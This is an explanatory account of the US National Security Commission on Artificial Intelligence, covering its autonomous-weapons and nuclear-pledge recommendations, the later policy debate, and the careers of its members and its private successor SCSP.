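International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The commissioners left the judgement about excessive harm to a human commander. They thought that once a person had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps alone. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea.

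The judgment about DoD's procedures is hard to reconcile with chapter 7's call for an entirely new type of TEVV. Those procedures include a legal review of every new weapon and DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and testers must re-examine a weapon after its operating state changes.

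Both claims can be true if officials refuse to approve any weapon they cannot test adequately. The procedures would then keep unsafe weapons out of service even while testing methods were poor. Existing methods may also be good enough for older weapons with narrow tasks, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles. But the commissioners made a stronger claim, that the procedures could ensure that the United States "will field safe and reliable" AI-enabled weapons. An approval process cannot ensure that without tests that distinguish reliable weapons from unreliable ones. Even keeping unsafe weapons out of service depends on officials being willing to refuse approval, which was harder to count on when the same report gave DoD until 2025 to become AI-ready.

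In a later study of AI testing for the Air Force, the National Academies cited the commission's warning about assurance. They found that the Air Force had adopted AI slowly and to a limited extent, so its approval process had not yet handled many hard cases.

### The dispute over civilian harm and a ban

In March 2021 Just Security, a website on national security law, published a response based on the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, so does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, or whom it will kill. A weapon that learns what to target is even harder to predict. This makes it difficult for a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, especially when the weapon is a drone that can roam among civilians. The ICRC wanted strict limits on the types of weapon and where they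 are used, with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. The article also suggested a moral case for ruling out autonomous weapons that target people directly.

The commissioners answered that AI could save civilians. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties. This is a good argument for better target recognition, but the same software could help a person decide whether to fire, which the ICRC's limits would allow. The case for letting a weapon fire without a human decision rests more on speed, and on the commissioners' claim, for which they cited no evidence, that requiring approval for every step might push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons.

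The commission gave three main reasons for opposing a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on a definition of these weapons. They could not verify each other's compliance without letting foreign inspectors see their code. Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. CAIDP, a group that works on AI and democratic values, asked the commission to reconsider after seeing the draft, but the final report kept the same position.

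The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international talks still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons in March 2026. Governments also describe the human role differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, noted that British policy refers to "meaningful human control", a phrase that the American directive avoids. Verification is a more serious obstacle than definition, which negotiators could settle. An inspector looking at a drone cannot easily tell whether its software will wait for a human order. These objections are weaker against the ICRC's limits on where and how forces use the weapons, because outsiders can sometimes observe that use. The commissioners left room for future rules on specific types of weapon if states could verify compliance.

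### Escalation and the nuclear pledge

The commissioners largely agreed with their critics about the risk of escalation. In November 2020 the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, arranged a meeting between the commission's representatives and arms control experts. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that the experts warned that AI-assisted command systems could make a battle move too fast for humans to understand and lead to unintended nuclear use. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, automatic "tripwires" that stop a system from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. Klare found all of these in the final report in some form.

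The commissioners made five recommendations to reduce such risks. They wanted the United States to:

- declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China
- discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries
- develop standards for autonomous weapons with allies
- research ways to verify future arms control agreements
- research technical means of stopping the weapons from spreading, such as locks against unauthorised users

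The nuclear declaration would restate existing policy and would still allow AI to help with tasks such as early warning. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could help address "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Countries that were confident their rivals were not automating nuclear launch would have less reason to do it themselves.

The incentives the commissioners described are closer to those of an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so confidence in the other side's restraint does not produce restraint. In the table below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst, with the American payoff first.

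| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates launch |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps human control** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US automates launch** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by making the same choice as its rival. It gets 4 rather than 3 by keeping human control if the rival keeps it, and 2 rather than 1 by automating if the rival automates. Swapping the 3s and 4s turns the table into a prisoner's dilemma, in which automating is better whatever the rival does.

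The difference matters because nobody can check whether a government is keeping the pledge. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would have a reason to sign and then cheat. In an assurance game, a government that trusts its rival to keep the pledge has no reason to cheat, so a pledge can help both sides settle on restraint. But this still depends on trust. If the numbers in the table are treated as real values, human control is the better choice only when the chance that the rival also keeps it is above one half.

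A pledge alone may not create that belief. Even a country that plans to automate does better if its rival does not (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), so it would make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this general point in 1990. Evidence about doctrine and command systems would be more persuasive, so there is reason to combine the pledge with the talks the commissioners proposed.

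Some governments may want to automate nuclear launches whatever the United States promises. In a note, the commissioners conceded that leaders might automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. They also cited reports that Russia had installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch. The usual explanation for that system is fear that a first strike would kill the leadership, and an American promise to keep humans in charge does little to remove that fear.

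The distinction also helps explain why the commissioners accepted an unverifiable nuclear pledge but rejected an unverifiable weapons ban. They expected AI to bring large advantages on the battlefield, so a country could gain by secretly breaking a ban, which makes the ban much closer to a real prisoner's dilemma than the pledge is.

The United States made the declaration in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the document the commissioners had suggested for it. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was notable because Chinese participants in earlier unofficial talks had been reluctant to make that promise, but it included no way to check compliance. Russia did not join the statement, and the United States had suspended strategic stability talks with Russia after it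 invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### What three AI safety groups had asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which work on catastrophic risk and AI safety, had sent the commission detailed advice. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) argued that a single-minded pursuit of technological advantage could itself make the country less safe.

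The final report matched the letter most closely on escalation. Its signatories had asked for emergency communication with rivals, new protocols for calming a crisis and human oversight of nuclear weapons. Besides the pledge and the talks, the commissioners suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The arms control experts had made similar requests, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

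On testing, the groups wanted TEVV to cover unlikely failures with catastrophic results, such as mass casualties, and wanted DoD to allow faster reviews only in rare circumstances. The commissioners accepted the general case for stricter testing but not the limit on faster reviews. They kept their own March 2020 proposal for a standing body of experts, which the groups had endorsed. This body would advise agencies as needed but would not hold the twice-yearly public briefings the groups wanted. The commissioners did not take up the groups' request for an executive order on autonomous weapons directing the State Department to study possible international rules, including a ban.

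The groups also asked government forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. In a short passage on the subject, the commissioners wrote that more general AI might bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and that the government should monitor progress and invest in keeping such systems in line with its goals and values. They attached no programme or budget to this advice.

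### Weapons policy since the final report

DoD updated Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the update kept the rule that commanders and operators must use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also added DoD's ethical principles for AI to the policy. A month later, the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. The declaration is the closest thing to the international standards the commissioners wanted, although it is not binding. An early version included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped it before other countries signed.

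The second Trump administration has put more weight on speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, DoD designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute confirmed that DoD wants to decide how much autonomy a weapon may have, rather than let its suppliers set limits.

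On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The commissioners had believed DoD already had to review it annually. CSIS wanted the new version to cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The weapons rules would then apply to a chain of programs like the one Horvitz and colleagues described.

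A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened TEVV or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. That April, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) had proposed that DoD award a contract only after the system had a certificate listing its tests, suitable uses and known ways of failing. The commissioners had recommended similar records in 2021 but had not made them a condition of purchase.

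## The successor project and the members' later roles, 2021 to 2026

On 5 October 2021, four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit that recommends ways for the United States to stay ahead in AI and other technologies. Schmidt chairs and funds it. Some other commissioners went on to run large companies or research bodies, and several of the commission's staff worked on technology policy in the Biden administration.

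### From a federal body to a private one

Much of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. In late 2025, SCSP's team page described 24 executives and staff, 15 of whom had worked for the commission, including its former chief of staff and general counsel. The page also listed four commissioners (Horvitz, Darby, Griffiths and Clyburn) among SCSP's current and former expert advisers.

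Work joined SCSP's board. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (SCSP, 2021) listed the other members as Michèle Flournoy, a former official under President Obama; Nadia Schadlow, a former official under President Trump; and Mac Thornberry, who had appointed Schmidt to the commission while in Congress.

Schmidt modelled SCSP on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. It brought prominent people together to write reports on defence, foreign policy and the economy. SCSP credits it with shaping the Eisenhower administration's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns. Rockefeller was also a very rich man paying for policy advice, so citing the precedent does little to rebut the complaints about Schmidt.

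As the commission closed, Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that Schmidt was committing his own money to its successor, SCSP. SCSP is legally a private foundation and a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation. Because it is not a federal commission, it is free of most of the duties that EPIC had gone to court to enforce.

| | The commission | SCSP |
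|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Congress and two cabinet secretaries | SCSP |
| Source of money | Defence budget | Schmidt's foundation |
| Meetings | Open to the public, after the 2020 court ruling | No legal duty to open them |
| Records | Subject to freedom of information requests | No legal duty to release them |
| Members' finances | Disclosed to the government, with criminal penalties for some conflicts | No equivalent duty |

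The government also arranged a public archive of the commission's reports, press releases and podcasts (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Angela Ponmakha became chief of staff at SCSP. Her job at the commission had included ensuring that it complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which does not cover SCSP.

Tax law requires a private foundation to file a public return each year and bars it from doing business with its main donor. The foundation pays a penalty tax if it lobbies, but it may publish nonpartisan research. SCSP can still recommend policies that would help companies in which Schmidt has invested. On a House witness form, he reported "numerous investments" and roles at companies including SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

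In April 2022 Winters called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. He wanted Congress to pay for its own expertise so it would not depend on outside groups with conflicts of interest. He also complained that an SCSP blog post had attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". The same week, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office.

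SCSP says it is nonpartisan in its work and bipartisan in its approach. Abigail Kukura, one of its directors, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that government had been receptive to the team since its time at the commission. A spokesperson for Schmidt said in Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (July 2023) that Schmidt had served under both parties and met every disclosure requirement.

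Washington has many think tanks that depend on one donor, and officials are free to ignore them. SCSP is unusual because its staff built their reputation and contacts at a publicly funded federal commission, then took both to a private employer.

### Advice on AI and surveys of the public

SCSP's early work on generative AI, which produces text and images, dealt partly with regulation. In 2023 it proposed that existing regulators govern AI sector by sector and concentrate on the most consequential uses. That November, SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework for identifying those uses by weighing their likely harms and benefits. This approach resembles the commission's standard of justified confidence. It also shows that SCSP accepted some regulation, despite what its blog had said a year earlier.

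SCSP also commissioned surveys from the polling company Gallup. In the 2025 survey, Gallup found that majorities favoured government regulation, independent testing by experts and cooperation with other countries. Four in five adults wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Public support for American AI weapons depended on whether other countries built them first, whereas the commission had been more willing for the United States to build them first.

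Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives the results of a web survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. The share who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68% in a year, and use had also grown. Trust was low and had barely changed, while optimism about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and the economy had fallen. Two-thirds supported on-the-job training in AI skills. More than twice as many people had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked another person.

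These results are awkward for SCSP, which wants rapid adoption, and it deserves credit for publishing them. They suggest that familiarity alone will not make people trust AI.

In October 2026 SCSP published *The Open Frontier*, subtitled *How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use. The subtitle keeps the commission's language of a race, but a country could win a diffusion race without building the most capable model. SCSP's other recent reports cover subjects far from the commission's original task, including electric cars, fusion energy and China's commercial space industry.

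### The private commissions on quantum technology and robotics

SCSP launched two commissions in March 2026, the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy and the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing. Both are private, although the second's name closely echoes that of the federal AI commission. SCSP described the quantum commission as "tasked with" developing a national strategy, a task SCSP itself had set. The robotics commission is "led and solely funded" by SCSP (Demaitre, 2026, *SCSP launches National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing*).

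Sitting senators make the private commissions look more official. Bajraktari chairs the quantum commission with Todd Young, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and the robotics commission with Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. Martin Heinrich could not join the federal commission because he was a sitting senator, so private commissions can now have a closer formal link to the Senate than the federal one had.

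The quantum commission's 14 members include the directors of the Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, an office director at DARPA, and executives from IBM, Google and the quantum computer maker IonQ. Another member, Jack Hidary, is the chief executive of SandboxAQ, a company Schmidt backed. Schmidt's foundation is therefore paying for a commission whose advice Hidary helps to write. When SCSP announced the members, it named Hidary's employer but did not mention Schmidt's stake.

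Companies and investors are even more prominent on the robotics commission. Of the 14 commissioners besides the co-chairs, ten work for or advise companies or investors, including Nvidia, General Motors, Boston Dynamics and the robot maker FANUC. The other four come from universities and a university laboratory. SCSP (2026) named the commission's four subjects as a national strategy, targets for using robots, support for American suppliers, and workers' skills, but no commissioner represents a trade union.

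SCSP had settled on much of its advice before it chose the commissioners. In a memo for the new Trump administration, SCSP (2025) had proposed a "Made in America Robotics Initiative" to build several robot production clusters with private investment.

The commission published ten preliminary findings on 13 October 2026. Its main conclusion, according to SCSP (2026), was that the United States leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* puts the United States narrowly ahead of China in innovation but behind it in industrial capacity, markets, talent and national leverage, which includes government strategy.

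The strongest figure in that comparison is China's 54% share of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The size of China's manufacturing industry explains only part of the gap, because its share of new robots is nearly twice its share of world manufacturing output, which is somewhat under 30%.

The final report is due in March 2027. SCSP plans to publish it and brief officials. SCSP has also given Congressional Robotics Caucus staff a standing invitation to observe the proceedings.

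Congress may create an official body with much the same task. House members introduced a bill for a National Commission on Robotics in February 2026, and four senators, including Young and Heinrich, followed in June, according to *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* (Demaitre, 2026). Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, who sits on SCSP's commission, welcomed the bill as a key step towards a national strategy.

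### What the commissioners and staff did next

| Commissioner | Later posts |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chair of SCSP from October 2021; chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, from March 2025 |
| Robert Work | Member of SCSP's board of advisors from October 2021 |
| Jason Matheny | White House posts on technology and national security, 2021–22; president of RAND, a policy research organisation, from July 2022 |
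| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft from 2020; member of President Biden's council of science advisers from 2021 |
| Andrew Moore | Left Google in early 2023; AI adviser to US Central Command from 2023; founder of Lovelace AI |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon from July 2021 |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle until September 2025, then executive vice chair of its board |
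| Gilman Louie | Head of America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund, from 2021 |

Matheny has probably had the most direct influence on AI safety policy. Under him, RAND advised on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Critics said the money gave one group of donors too much say over AI policy. Others had made a similar criticism of Schmidt. Matheny was also one of the first trustees of a trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, an AI company. He stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work.

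Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to redesign known toxins and found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. After the suppliers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. In June 2025 Horvitz criticised a proposed ban on state AI laws, saying it would hold the technology back. Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for the ban at the time.

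Jassy and Catz were less involved in public policy but contributed greatly to the industry's growth. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In January 2025 Oracle joined OpenAI in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

Louie's fund invests in technologies that matter to national security. The Tech Transparency Project obtained emails showing that in the summer of 2021, while still a commissioner, Louie discussed the plan with Chris McGuire, a White House adviser and former commission staff member. The group argued that the fund was positioning itself to profit from the CHIPS and Science Act. The fund replied that it had neither applied for nor received money under the act.

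McGuire was one of several staff members who moved into government. PJ Maykish, who had led the commission's classified research, joined the National Security Council in 2021 to set up a portfolio on technology competition with China, and then moved to SCSP. Seth Center became deputy envoy in the State Department's office for critical and emerging technology. Jenilee Keefe Singer, a director of legislative affairs at the commission, has also worked as a senior AI policy adviser at NIST and now handles government relations for SCSP.

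### Schmidt on winning the race

The second half of the commission's final report was called "Winning the Technology Competition", and its leaders kept repeating that message after the commission closed. At a press briefing in September 2022, Work called SCSP the "follow-on" to the commission and said of the competition that "we must win it" (transcript in George Washington University, 2022).

Schmidt was already qualifying this in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that year. He wrote that rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities even as they compete, and that the United States and China needed to keep working together in some areas.

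He went further in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three opposed a government crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build it first. They expected China to see such a programme as a threat to its survival and respond with sabotage.

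"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence exposes itself to cyber attacks on its training runs and, in the last resort, to physical attacks on its data centres. Because sabotage is fairly easy and every major power has reason to use it, the paper reasons, no state can expect to succeed, so none should try. It calls this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. It recommends that governments make the threat of sabotage clearer and safer by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and letting each other inspect AI projects. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening American chip production.

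Critics, including three researchers at RAND, doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state practising AI deterrence would have to strike before its rival succeeded, and it might have little idea how close the rival was, because satellites can detect large data centres but not better training methods.

Mistaken attacks are a danger because sabotage can be worthwhile even when the threat is unlikely. Suppose sabotage would work, and let *c* be the harm to the country that carries it out, including any retaliation. Let *L* be the loss that country would suffer if its rival gained control of superintelligence, and *p* the chance that the rival is about to do so. Sabotage is then worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 20 times *c*, the country should attack once it thinks *p* is above 5%. Attacks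 launched at around that level of confidence would be mistaken about 19 times in 20.

A government needs less evidence to justify an attack when the stakes are higher. The paper's argument depends on very high stakes, so it also implies frequent false alarms unless countries can monitor each other's laboratories closely. The inspections it proposes would help, but countries that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need of deterrence. The argument is more convincing as a warning against a crash programme than as a plan for stability.

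In August 2025 Schmidt and his colleague Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI. They thought nobody knew when it would arrive, and that China was putting more effort into using the AI that already existed. Schmidt therefore still wanted the United States to compete with China, but he had changed his mind about what it should try to win. He also remained involved in military AI through his drone company, Swift Beat, which had agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that use AI.

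### Later commissions

Congress used the same model in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 to create the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Young chaired it and Schmidt was a member. In its April 2025 report, the commission warned that China was close to dominating biotechnology and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. Congress included several of the commission's proposals in the defence law it passed that December.

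Congress changed the design by giving seats to sitting members of both houses, who could then promote the recommendations themselves, and by placing the body in the legislative branch. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply there, so a lawsuit like EPIC's would probably fail against it.

Private organisations have also used the commission format. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) came from the think tank's own Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Young as an honorary co-chair. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's notice for a panel discussion, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, listed the AI commission among the most effective efforts on emerging technology. The notice is hardly an independent assessment, since it praised the Solarium commission in the same way.

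In October 2026 Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, called for a new federal commission with a different purpose from the NSCAI's. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) noted that the heads of the leading AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation. She wanted Congress to bring together its own committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. The commission would advise on the government's role, the legal duties of AI companies, how to share information about risks, and agreements with other countries, including China.

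Baird's precedents were the commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, the 9/11 Commission, and a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in 2002, before the 9/11 Commission existed. She did not mention the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Markle task force shows that a private body can do useful preparatory work for an official one, and the most favourable view of SCSP's work on robotics is that it is preparation of this kind.

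Baird wanted a first report within six months so that the new Congress could act on it by spring. The AI commission, which had missed a similar deadline, would have been a useful precedent for her timetable.
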